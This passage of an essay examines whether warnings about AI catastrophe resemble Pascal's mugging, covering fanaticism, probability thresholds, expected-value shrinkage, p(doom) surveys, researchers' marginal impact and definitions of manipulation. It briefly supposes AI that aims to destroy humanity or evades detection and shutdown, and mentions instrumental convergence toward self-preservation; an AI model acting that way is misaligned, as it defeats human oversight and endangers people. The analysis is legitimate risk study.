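She makes 50,000 trades with the devil within an hour and, predictably, dies that night. Each trade looked like an excellent deal, but by making them all she gave up a certain year of life for what was almost certainly nothing.

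If she was right to make every trade, the correct theory of value is what Beckstead and Thomas call reckless. It implies that for any sure good, however great, and any probability, however tiny, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better than the sure good. Other philosophers call nearly the same view fanaticism. If she should have refused one of the trades, the correct theory is timid. It implies that at some point a tiny fall in the probability outweighs any increase in the prize, however large.

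She might instead say that each ticket is better than the one before but that the last is not better than the first. Her preferences would then be intransitive, meaning that she prefers B to A and C to B without preferring C to A. If she thinks the last ticket is worse than the first, as most people would, she should be willing to pay the devil to undo all the trades. He could then offer her the same trades again, and she would be as easy to exploit as Pascal.

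No theory can avoid all of these results. If every trade is an improvement, and a series of improvements always leads to something better, then the last ticket must be better than the first. Expected-value reasoning is reckless if value has no upper limit and timid if it has one.

If a theory is timid because it puts a ceiling on how good the universe can be, then the value of helping people in extreme poverty depends on how many happy lives there have been in remote galaxies. Enough of those lives would bring the universe close to the ceiling and leave almost nothing to gain. Beckstead and Thomas find it implausible that distant events nobody can influence should matter so much to what people ought to do here.

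Recklessness has consequences at least as strange. A reckless person who thinks an infinite good is possible will prefer any chance of it to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine our distant descendants, who have reached the limits of technology and are nearly certain, and right, that they can never achieve infinite value. They can either build a magnificent finite utopia or spend their resources looking for a way to achieve infinite value anyway. If they are reckless, they will probably keep looking even as they grow more certain that they will fail.

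Beckstead and Thomas add that timid people may have to behave recklessly too. Some philosophers think that a person who is unsure which moral theory is true should weigh the theories by expected utility, as she weighs ordinary risks. If she does, and gives even slight credence to a reckless theory, the vast values in that theory will dominate her decisions. This may be a reason to handle moral uncertainty differently.

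Wilkinson thinks fanaticism is the least bad option. He asks readers to imagine having $2,000 to give to charity. They could fund bed nets, which would certainly save one life, or research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, positronium computers might sustain infinitely many blissful lives. Even if the chance that this donation would make the difference were 1 in 10^100, the research would have the higher expected value. Wilkinson admits that this conclusion goes against his own intuition.

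He distrusts the intuition because people judge small probabilities badly. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These findings weaken the case against fanaticism but do little to support fanaticism itself. If people misjudge a 1 per cent chance, their feeling that each of the devil's trades is a good one may also be wrong when the numbers become large enough.

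Wilkinson therefore puts more weight on arguments about consistency. He argues that someone who rejects fanaticism may have to find out how good life was in ancient Egypt to choose between two charities, for the same reason that distant galaxies matter to the timid. She may even know that she would prefer the same charity whatever she learned about remote events, yet be unable to prefer it until she learns about them. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson defends the argument about Egypt against later objections from the philosophers Jeffrey Russell and Zachary Goodsell.

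Even if Wilkinson is right, Pascal may still have reason to keep his wallet. Fanaticism is a view about how to choose between gambles when their probabilities are known. A fanatic still has to decide how likely the mugger is to keep his promise, and whether there is a better use for ten livres. If research into positronium has a slightly higher chance of producing an equally vast good, a consistent fanatic will fund the research instead. But fanaticism makes him vulnerable to anyone who can influence his estimates of tiny probabilities, which are the ones he is least able to check.

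### Ways out and their costs

The oldest response is to treat very small chances as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in a letter of 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has recently defended it. Monton argues that people live only once and make too few decisions for extreme long shots to succeed. Wilkinson replies that this may be a good reason for caution about one's own life, but the fate of the world depends on countless people's decisions, and over enough decisions even long shots succeed. The Earth has far too few people for this to work with chances like 1 in 10^100, but Wilkinson suggests in a footnote that the universe may contain infinitely many decision-makers.

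Any threshold also gives different results depending on whether one considers actions singly or together. Lewis estimates that crossing a British road without looking both ways carries perhaps an 8 in a million risk of injury. If people ignored risks of that size, they would never look, and many more of them would be hurt over a lifetime. Similarly, a million donors to a charity might each lower a risk by one in a billion and together lower it by one in a thousand. If the threshold lay between those two figures, each donor could ignore a cause that the group ought to support.

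Ignoring every very improbable outcome also causes trouble because outcomes can be subdivided. A 50 per cent chance of ten happy years consists of countless particular ways those years might go, each extremely improbable, and someone who ignored them all would think the chance worthless. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this by ignoring only the best and worst extremes of a gamble, except to break ties. But their rule still changes abruptly at the threshold. Creating one life with a probability just above the threshold would count for more than creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below it, even if the two probabilities differed by a few trillionths of a per cent.

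A second proposal is to put a limit on value. If the value of happy years approaches a ceiling, the mugger can promise vastly more of them without making his offer much better. Beckstead and Thomas test this by comparing two coin tosses. In the first, heads brings 10^10 years of happiness and tails brings an hour of misery. In the second, heads brings 10^80 years of happiness and tails an hour and one second of misery. If 10^10 years are already close enough to the ceiling, the extra second outweighs all the extra years and the first gamble is better, which is hard to believe. A limit on how bad things can get is even harder to accept, because it would mean that beyond a certain point, more people suffering made almost no difference.

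For AI, a ceiling on value would mainly affect arguments that depend on the far future. The deaths of 8 billion people would still be an enormous loss under any ceiling that fits ordinary moral judgement, so the calculation at $125,000 a life would stand. Someone who adopts a ceiling to avoid paying the mugger still has to consider whether the programme works.

A third response is to believe larger promises less. Pascal does this early in Bostrom's dialogue, and it is common sense, since liars can name any sum they like. If the probability p of receiving a reward N is never more than k/N, for some constant k, then p × N never exceeds k, however much the mugger promises. In a comment on Yudkowsky's original post, the economist Robin Hanson defended such a rule on the grounds that very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of vast numbers of others, so anyone who seems to be in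 that position has probably made a mistake.

Yudkowsky later pointed out that someone who followed this rule might have to reject overwhelming evidence that an action really would affect vast numbers of people. How serious this objection is depends on the starting probability. If it is 1 in 10^16, about 53 independent pieces of evidence, each of which doubles the odds, would bring it to about even. That is a demanding standard, but scientists have established stranger things. If the starting probability is 1 in 3↑↑↑↑3, human beings could never collect enough evidence to learn that the mugger was telling the truth, even if he was.

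Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a more general method in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He treats an estimate of how much good an action will do as a noisy measurement, and combines it with what one knew beforehand about actions of that kind. If the values of such actions and the errors in the estimates both follow bell curves, the standard formula is

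adjusted estimate = (e² × m + s² × x) / (e² + s²),

where x is the estimate, e its typical error, m the average value of such actions and s how widely their values vary around that average. The less reliable the estimate, the closer the answer moves to m.

Suppose that charities do one unit of good per dollar on average, with a standard deviation s of 1. A new charity claims to do 100 units. If the typical error in such a claim is 1, the adjusted estimate is 50.5. If the error is 10, the estimate falls to about 2, and if it is 100, to about 1.01. If the charity instead claims 1,000 units on equally weak grounds, so that the error grows to 1,000, the adjusted estimate is about 1.001, which is lower than the 1.01 for the smaller claim. Past a certain point, a bigger claim with no better support lowers the adjusted estimate, so Pascal's mugger would do better to offer evidence than to promise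 more.

The method works this well partly because it assumes a bell curve. A bell curve with an average of 1 and a spread of 1 makes an action a hundred times better than average practically impossible, yet the eradication of smallpox was probably at least that much better than most health programmes. If a few actions are thousands of times better than the rest, one should shrink high estimates less. It is also unclear which actions are comparable to preventing a catastrophe from superintelligence. One person might compare it with earlier predictions of the end of the world, and another with work to make powerful technologies safe, and they would start from very different averages.

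Karnofsky's method still seems the most useful of these for someone listening to a warning about AI. It doesn't resolve the disagreement between the reckless and the timid, and two listeners may shrink the same estimate by different amounts. But both listeners have reason to ask where the estimate came from, and a speaker can change their minds with a good answer.

### Precaution and rival catastrophes

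Some people would avoid these calculations by appealing to the precautionary principle. In the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This rule determines which side gets the benefit of the doubt without multiplying probabilities by stakes. It also lets people reject measures that cost too much and question whether a threat is credible. Stronger versions forbid an activity until someone has proved it safe. Like Pascal's wager, they make the mere possibility of disaster decisive, and Leben's objection applies to them too, since inaction might also be disastrous.

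In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2026) still multiplies probability by stakes, but he asks for more before anyone acts on the result. He had earlier criticised the safety assessments for experiments that, on one speculative theory, might have produced particles that could set off a runaway reaction and destroy the Earth. Physicists had put the chance of disaster at no more than 2 in 100,000, which some found reassuring. Kent pointed out that this limit allowed for about 100,000 expected deaths among people then alive, and very roughly 10^13 if future lives were counted. Colleagues resisted even the elementary point that the size of the disaster mattered as well as its probability.

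Kent says there are too many such hypotheses for all of them to deserve action. He asks for a lower limit on the probability, an upper limit on the impact, and a search for other hypotheses whose probability times impact is at least as high. The limits would stop a mugger from relying on a probability that might be zero or a reward that can always grow. The search would stop him from presenting his story as the only one to consider.

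Kent then applies these standards to his own argument. He thinks there is about a 1 per cent chance that physics beyond quantum theory will make computers, and therefore AI, much more powerful in the medium term, and he wants humans to discover that physics before machines do. He admits that probabilities a thousand times lower than his would still justify the research, unless Pascal's mugging requires a very large discount. His argument is therefore a borderline case by the test of whether evidence could change the conclusion, though he deserves credit for making this clear to the reader.

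When the rival risks all threaten extinction, the number of future lives cancels out of the comparison, because engineered pandemics, asteroids and AI would each destroy the same future. Suppose $1 billion spent on AI would lower the risk of extinction by one in a million, and the same sum spent on pandemics would lower it by one in 100,000. The pandemic spending is ten times better whether 8 billion lives are at stake or 10^16. Someone who wants the money to go to AI has to show that it would lower the risk of extinction by more there.

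## Are the chances small, and which chance counts?

Advocates whose warnings get compared to Pascal's mugging usually reply that the mugger is almost certainly lying, whereas the chance of an AI catastrophe isn't tiny. The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price gives a careful version of this reply in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which answers a *Nature* editorial that had dismissed talk of extinction as fearmongering. He argues that the worse a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

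His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after its launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had made the seals in its booster rockets fail. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals, had predicted such a catastrophe six months earlier and spent hours the day before the launch arguing for a delay. One NASA official said he was appalled by their recommendation, another asked whether they wanted him to wait until "next April", and Thiokol's managers overruled them. NASA's management was aiming for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. The engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed afterwards put the risk at about 1 in 100. The shuttles flew 135 missions and lost two crews, so the engineers' estimate was much closer.

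A chance of 1 in 100 is small, yet nobody would call those engineers Pascal's muggers. For a technology that threatened the whole species, Price would tolerate far less risk, at most roughly the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, which he puts at 1 in 10 million flights. He accepts that people could abuse his principle to block almost anything by claiming a big enough disaster, and says that any practical answer must rely on the expertise of those raising the alarm. But he thinks the problem doesn't arise for AI, "where claimed probabilities of disaster are very far from tiny". A mugger can claim a high probability as easily as a large reward, though, so Price's reply works only if listeners have good reason to believe the people making the estimates.

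The word "nonzero" adds to the confusion. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, defends the standard argument that a superintelligence could threaten humanity. He concedes that the argument fails if there are moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent machine would discover and obey. He doubts that such truths exist but can't rule them out, so he concludes that this possibility lowers the risk but leaves it nonzero. In a footnote he says he is wary of such statements because people take "nonzero" to mean "very small". His own estimate for the next hundred years is close to the 10 per cent that the philosopher Toby Ord published in 2020. Häggström is right that "nonzero" doesn't imply "very small", since 60 per cent is nonzero too. But the argument in his paper establishes only that the risk is nonzero, and he leaves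 his reasons for the 10 per cent figure to a separate book.

### The chance of making a difference

NASA could have prevented the *Challenger* accident by waiting for a warmer day, so the chance of disaster was nearly the same as the chance that a delay would avert it. With AI, the chance of disaster may be much higher than the chance that a given action would avert it. In April 2026 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that people who answer the charge of Pascal's mugging with a high p(doom) are citing the wrong probability.

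He imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. In a dark alley, a stranger offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for a man's wallet. The man thinks the chance that the stranger can do this is 1 in a "bajillion", but the stranger reminds him that the coin will decide the fate of ten bajillion people. When the man protests that this sounds like Pascal's mugging, the stranger says it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50 per cent.

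Nobody would hand over a wallet on hearing that. The baseline probability is high, but paying the stranger would hardly change it. Similarly, Bostrom's Pascal is practically certain to miss his quadrillions of happy days if he refuses, but that doesn't make the mugger's offer a good one.

Thornley doesn't conclude that work on AI safety is a mugging, because he thinks an ordinary reader's chance of averting catastrophe is high enough. His reasons are that the outcome is still unsettled and that the reader is at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. This argument is weak, because if each person in a chain of four links has a 1 in 100 chance of persuading the next, the message has a 1 in 100 million chance of reaching the president. People who want the opposite policy are also just as close to the president.

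A better defence is that small marginal chances are normal in any large undertaking. Yudkowsky argued that when a big project must either succeed or fail, each extra dollar can add only slightly to the probability of success. Lewis's examples from safety engineering show that the same is true of one careful building inspection. A commenter quoted Yudkowsky's argument in 2022, years after he made it, under a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. The post was so gloomy about humanity's prospects that readers asked whether further work had become a Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky would call it a Pascal's wager only if the whole route to a good outcome had a tiny chance and someone used the size of the payoff to shut down discussion of whether the money should go to a different risk.

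A government and an individual therefore need different numbers. The government decides whether to have a large programme, so it should ask how much the whole programme would lower the risk. Someone choosing a career decides only whether to add one person to it, and has to weigh that person's effect against what they would give up. One effective altruist, who put the chance that a single worker averts catastrophe at 50 in a million or less, thought it Pascalian to devote a career to such odds but not to vote on similar odds, because voting takes so little time. Another accepted the odds but replied that nobody would call a lottery with a 1 in 20,000 chance of winning Pascalian if the tickets were worth more on average than they cost.

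### One researcher's chance

Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, tried to work out such a chance. He was a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania deciding what to do after graduation, and he meant his assumptions to be pessimistic. In outline, the calculation is

Δp = baseline probability × share of the risk removed × chance that nobody equally good would have done the work.

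Hazem set the baseline risk at 0.75 per cent and assumed that each doubling of all the research ever done on AI safety would remove 5 per cent of it. A new graduate might work for 3.6 years before human-level AI ended the career, which Hazem counted as 1.7 years of average work because beginners produce less. The field's total is about 15,000 years, so the graduate adds about 0.00016 of a doubling and removes about 0.0008 per cent of the risk. He put the chance that nobody equally good would have filled the job at 30 per cent. Multiplying the baseline risk, the share removed and this 30 per cent gives about 1 in 54 million.

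That chance sounds Pascalian and is far below the one-in-a-million limit Lewis suggested. But with 8 billion people alive, it means one person would save about 150 lives in expectation in under four years, without counting future people. Hazem did count future people, about 90 billion after discounting for other dangers. In his spreadsheet, he valued the career at $13.6 million in donations to GiveWell's top charities, somewhat more than these rounded inputs would give.

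In May 2026 Hazem added a correction. He had attributed the 0.75 per cent to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, but one of its members told him that its 2022 estimate was 25 per cent. He had also cited a forecast for the arrival of human-level AI that did not exist. Hazem had used the chatbot Claude to find sources and thought other numbers were probably wrong too. He now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. A commenter on *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* replied that the other inputs looked about right and that the correction only strengthens the case. With a baseline of 25 per cent, the chance rises to about 1 in 1.6 million.

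The 5 per cent figure for how much safety research reduces the risk is a bigger problem than the baseline. Nobody has measured that reduction, and Hazem took his figure from the low end of a range suggested in a forum comment. If today's research is useless for the systems that matter, the marginal probability is zero whatever the baseline.

*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* uses a simpler method, dividing the field's assumed effect on the risk by the number of researchers. Its pessimistic version assumes that 10,000 researchers together have a 1 per cent chance of lowering the risk by 1 percentage point. The middle version assumes that 2,500 researchers together have a 50 per cent chance of lowering it by 5 points.

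| Estimate | Chance that one researcher averts catastrophe |
|---|---|
| *Estimates of the expected utility gain*, pessimistic | 1 in 100 million |
| Hazem, baseline of 0.75 per cent | 1 in 54 million |
| Hazem, baseline of 25 per cent | 1 in 1.6 million |
| *Estimates of the expected utility gain*, middle | 1 in 100,000 |

The highest figure is a thousand times the lowest. Both of the shorter estimates assume that extinction is certain if nobody does the research. Someone who puts that chance at 10 per cent should divide both estimates by about ten.

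*How much does work in AI safety help the world?* suggests a benchmark for when such a chance is too small. Fewer than 10 billion people are alive, and together they may have a great deal of influence over the future, so anyone whose chance is much worse than 1 in 10 billion can probably find a better use for their share of that influence. Every estimate in the table is well above this benchmark. But that shows only that the career beats an average share of humanity's influence, not that it is the best career open to a particular person.

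All of these estimates also assume that the work helps. In Thornley's story, the stranger either fixes the coin or does nothing, but one of Thornley's readers objected that people who try to make AI safer may make it more dangerous. Many people in the field believe that some of its respected projects have this effect, though they disagree about which ones. Suppose a researcher has a 60 per cent chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount. The net benefit is only 1 in 5 million, and at even odds it is zero. Someone considering this career would learn more by finding out whether a line of research also helps companies build stronger systems than by refining an estimate of p(doom).

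### What researchers and forecasters have estimated

The baseline probability has had far more attention. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 89 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting real events) and 80 experts on the risks in question. They debated with one another before giving final answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, collected another round of answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. The Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) reports the new results.

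| Who answered, and when | What they were estimating | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 89 superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 80 experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no date given | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | median 10%, mean 18.3% |

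The means are well above the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. The rows also don't all describe the same event, so someone who expects machines to take permanent control but keep people alive would give a high answer in the surveys and a low one in the tournament.

The median for AI researchers doubled in a year, but this may overstate how much opinion changed, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. When AI Impacts pooled three wordings of the question in the newer survey, only 51 per cent of the 1,489 respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more. A few more answers of 5 per cent would have pulled the pooled median below 10 per cent.

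AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got replies from about a tenth of them. Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply than dismissive ones, or less likely, and we can't tell which from the response rate alone. Researchers at the leading companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts drew its list from. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published, so they predate the Hugging Face attack and the other events that alarmed people in the summer of 2026.

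Less careful samples can produce widely different figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people who had chosen to attend a Harvard talk on the subject a version of the AI Impacts question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5 per cent. Palisade Research has published interviews with 12 current and former employees of AI companies. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss, and Nanda said at least 10 per cent, which he called absurdly high. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts and that those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview. Individual estimates collected in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) range from below 0.01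 per cent, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning to find out what explains this spread. They fell into two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they may not be able to control. The least concerned were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Among all respondents, 63 per cent knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to preserve itself and acquire resources.

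Some sceptics might worry if they read more about AI risk, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about it, just as believers know more theology than atheists who never took an interest. Most of the safety researchers in Field's sample came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, and the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

Similar percentages can also refer to very different disasters. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent was for human extinction within a decade. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* describes a panel of more than 270 experts, convened by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, who estimated a 10 per cent chance that, without more safeguards, AI would kill more than a million people or cause over $100 billion in financial losses within five years. A severe cyberattack could cause losses on that scale without killing anybody.

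In late spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a disaster between these two, an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10 per cent of the world's population. Bloomberg called the institute's surveys the best attempt it knew of to forecast AI, in an article that Insider.gr carried in Greek. Bloomberg said that nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone, and that the next best answer is that it probably won't, though the chances are still worryingly high.

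Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent, about 1 in 260, is thousands of times Lewis's limit. So advocates are right that most people who have given estimates don't think the baseline probability is tiny. It is harder to decide whether anyone should believe those estimates.

### Do the numbers mean anything?

Some critics call AI warnings Pascalian because they object to basing laws on personal probability estimates with no track record, not because they think the chance is small. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued at length in 2024 that these probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy. Forecasters have no past cases to count and no established theory to calculate from, so they have only their personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone has shown skill at judging events this rare.

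Forecasters' scores don't help much here, because a superforecaster could overestimate the chances of rare disasters a hundredfold for years and keep an excellent record. Tournament organisers often grade a forecast by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If it doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 1 per cent gets a penalty of 0.0001, and one who said 0.01 per cent gets a penalty of 0.00000001. Both are tiny compared with the 0.25 penalty for saying 50 per cent.

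Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, makes a related complaint in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She says scientific claims have to be falsifiable, or they become like religious arguments. Hubinger's forecast does badly by this standard, because even someone who gives extinction a 10 per cent chance should expect everyone to be alive in 2036. The steps behind the forecast are easier to test. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps that making a virus is like building with Lego without instructions, because the order, the temperature and the surroundings all have to be right. Biologists can investigate how much of this difficulty an AI could overcome, and their findings should change the estimates.

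Some philosophers have tried to estimate the chance of catastrophe by listing the ways humanity could survive. Scientific obstacles might keep AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy us, or governments might ban it. If neither happens, powerful AI might not aim to destroy us, or people might reliably detect and switch off any that did. Catastrophe requires all four safeguards to fail. If each has a 50 per cent chance of failing once those before it have failed, the chance of catastrophe is about 6 per cent. At 90 per cent each it is 66 per cent, and at 10 per cent each it is 1 in 10,000. Two people who disagree about the chance of catastrophe can use this method to find out which safeguard they disagree about, though it doesn't settle who is right.

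The wording of a question affects experts' answers as well as the public's. In the AI Impacts survey from December 2024, researchers expected an even chance by 2042 that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Researchers asked when every occupation could be automated gave 2098. The two dates seem inconsistent, since an occupation consists of tasks, and AI Impacts couldn't fully explain the gap. If a change of wording can move experts' answers by 56 years, nobody should rely heavily on the difference between 5 and 10 per cent. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also objects to the framing of the extinction question. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method.

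Price replies that rough numbers are unavoidable. The *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either, and people managing risks routinely use imprecise and disputed probabilities because they must choose, and "doing nothing" is one of the options. But the engineers knew their own rocket and had seen earlier ones fly, so their 1 in 100 had more evidence behind it than any figure for superintelligence. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar point to Price's, using an analogy with visiting aliens. Nobody has a theory of how the aliens would behave, but if people could roughly choose their goals before they landed, it would obviously be worth choosing carefully.

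A government that refuses to name a probability of extinction can still act as if it had one. Suppose a measure would cost $1 trillion, including the forgone benefits of AI, and would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $10 million, the measure is worth its cost whenever the baseline probability is above 1 in 8,000. A government that accepts those figures but rejects the measure is acting as if the probability were lower than 1 in 8,000.

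Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have governments choose policies that do some good whatever the true probability is. That is sensible for cheap measures, such as preparing for cyberattacks, but governments can't use it to decide whether to adopt an expensive one. If a $1 trillion measure removed a tenth of the risk, the baseline would have to exceed only 1 in 8,000. Even the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent would justify the spending, and the disagreement over p(doom) would make no difference. If the measure removed only a thousandth of the risk, the baseline would have to exceed 1.25 per cent. The superforecasters would then reject it and the tournament's experts, at 3 per cent, would accept it. The government would need to know whose estimate to trust and, even more, whether the measure removes a tenth of the risk, a thousandth or none.

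## What makes an influence manipulative?

Suppose a campaigner tells a public meeting that AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within ten years. He describes a child dying of a plague that a machine designed, then asks the audience to sign a petition against building superintelligence. A listener calls this manipulation. Whether she is right depends on what the campaigner believes, what he is trying to do, and which definition of manipulation is correct.

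Philosophers agree more about rational persuasion and coercion than about manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people reasons, and coercion leaves them with no acceptable alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, major revision 2026) introduces manipulation with the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans but has run out of arguments. He might nag her, sulk, or make her feel guilty. He might also heighten a fear she has about her plan until she changes her mind. This last tactic is quite close to what a campaigner does when warning about AI risk. But according to the same entry, graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking are not obviously manipulative, although they also heighten a fear in order to change a choice.

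### Getting round people's reason

One idea is that manipulation bypasses reason, but taken literally, this definition excludes most of what people call manipulation. When Irving makes Tonya feel guilty, she still thinks about what to do, and her guilt is one of the things she considers. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest example of bypassing reason if it worked as people imagine, with a message too brief to notice making an audience buy Coke without thinking, but it almost certainly doesn't work that well.

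A looser definition counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, which is too broad. A man who wears his best suit to an interview hopes to impress the employer, though one day's clothes are poor evidence of what he is usually like. Nobody would call him manipulative. One could reply that emotions and impressions are part of reasoning, so some appeals to them are rational. But we would then need a way to tell the rational appeals from the others, and the definition was supposed to provide one.

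Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who study online manipulation, define manipulation as influence that the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This covert influence account fits the effects of wording. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when the surgeon says 90 per cent survive it than when she says 10 per cent die. Few patients would notice that the wording had swayed them.

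Guilt trips are the hardest case for this account. In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, a workshop draft by the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a holiday in Brazil. Her father thinks she should save her money, but instead of saying so, he spends a weekend telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes to such a dangerous country. Janice cancels the trip, even though she may see exactly what he is doing.

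The philosopher Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, adds that the account wrongly makes manipulation depend on the victim rather than the manipulator. On this view, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride has not manipulated him if the buyer sees through it, even though the salesman did exactly what he would have done to a less alert customer. Klenk worries that this shifts responsibility to the victim and encourages governments to educate the public when they should be restraining manipulators. It seems right to say that the salesman attempted to manipulate the buyer, but the guilt trip would still be a counterexample.

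Others have suggested that manipulators hide their intentions rather than their methods. In *Manipulation in Politics*, Robert Noggle (2021) tests this on the Daisy advertisement from the 1964 American presidential election. It showed a small child counting petals just before a nuclear explosion, and insinuated that the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, was likely to start a nuclear war. People often cite it as a classic example of political manipulation, even though every viewer could tell that it was meant to frighten them into voting against Goldwater.

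The campaigner at the meeting is equally open about his technique and his aim, so he does not manipulate anyone by these definitions. A video maker who secretly took money to give the same speech would more plausibly be manipulating viewers, because they couldn't easily find out who was trying to influence them.

### Trickery and pressure

The most influential definition comes from *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle 1996), which compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers that a manipulator can operate. Each lever has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what people think they have most reason to do. Emotions should fit the situation and draw attention to things in proportion to their importance. On this trickery account, to manipulate someone is to try to move their levers away from these settings. Iago manipulates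 Othello by using hints and a misplaced handkerchief to make him suspect his wife, then working on his jealousy until he kills her.

Trickery in this sense doesn't require a falsehood. Noggle imagines a couple, Jack and Jill, who are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jill is anxious because her employer may soon lay off many people, and Jack reminds her of this so that she will be too worried to argue. Her fear may be reasonable, but it has nothing to do with the decision.

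Claudia Mills gives a narrower account, in which the manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. Barnhill's counterexample is a house seller who bakes cookies before an open day because the smell will make buyers keener. The seller offers no reasons, but Barnhill still counts this as manipulation. She does not count it as manipulation when a baker puts fresh cookies in an open window, since a good smell is an acceptable motive for buying a cookie. She accepts most of Noggle's definition but adds that the target must fall short of the ideal in a way that typically goes against the target's interests, or is likely to on this occasion.

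Barnhill also uses the definition to explain arguments about sad films. People who call a film manipulative think it makes viewers sadder than the events deserve, while its defenders think the sadness is about right. Many arguments about AI warnings may be similar, with each side judging the fear by its own view of the danger.

It is hard to explain manipulation as trickery in cases where the target makes no mistake. In Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a husband who cooks horribly tells his wife that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he made. If he means it, her belief is true and her worry is reasonable, yet the threat is plainly emotional blackmail.

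Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King had such cases in mind in their 1986 book on medical consent. A doctor lets a patient know that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced he needs it but takes it because he finds it awkward to resist. On the pressure account, this is manipulation because the doctor's influence is stronger than persuasion and weaker than coercion. But some manipulation involves no pressure. Iago puts none on Othello, who takes him for a friend. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one way of manipulating people.

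A warning is not pressure in this sense. When the campaigner says AI may kill his listeners, he reports a danger he does not control. But if he adds that anyone who refuses to sign must not love their children, he attaches a penalty to refusing, as the doctor does.

In 1978 Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as influencing someone by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. In one of his examples, a wife sets out to seduce her husband so that he will miss his weekly poker game. He accuses her of manipulating him, and she admits it at once. She deceives nobody, but she uses a desire that she expects to overcome his resolve. Similarly, if people reason badly about small chances, a speaker who knowingly relies on this when warning of an unlikely disaster may be playing on a weakness, even if everything he says is true.

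Such a definition joins the two kinds with "or" but doesn't explain what they have in common. In 2025 Noggle suggested that both work by causing mistakes. Trickery causes a mistaken belief or feeling, while pressure makes people choose against their own better judgement. This account fits the poker player better than the blackmailed wife, who may be sensible to eat the lunch. Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen doubt that any definition can cover every case. If they are right, the woman at the back of the meeting should say which feature of the speech she objects to, and let others judge whether it is objectionable.

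### The speaker's standard or the objective one?

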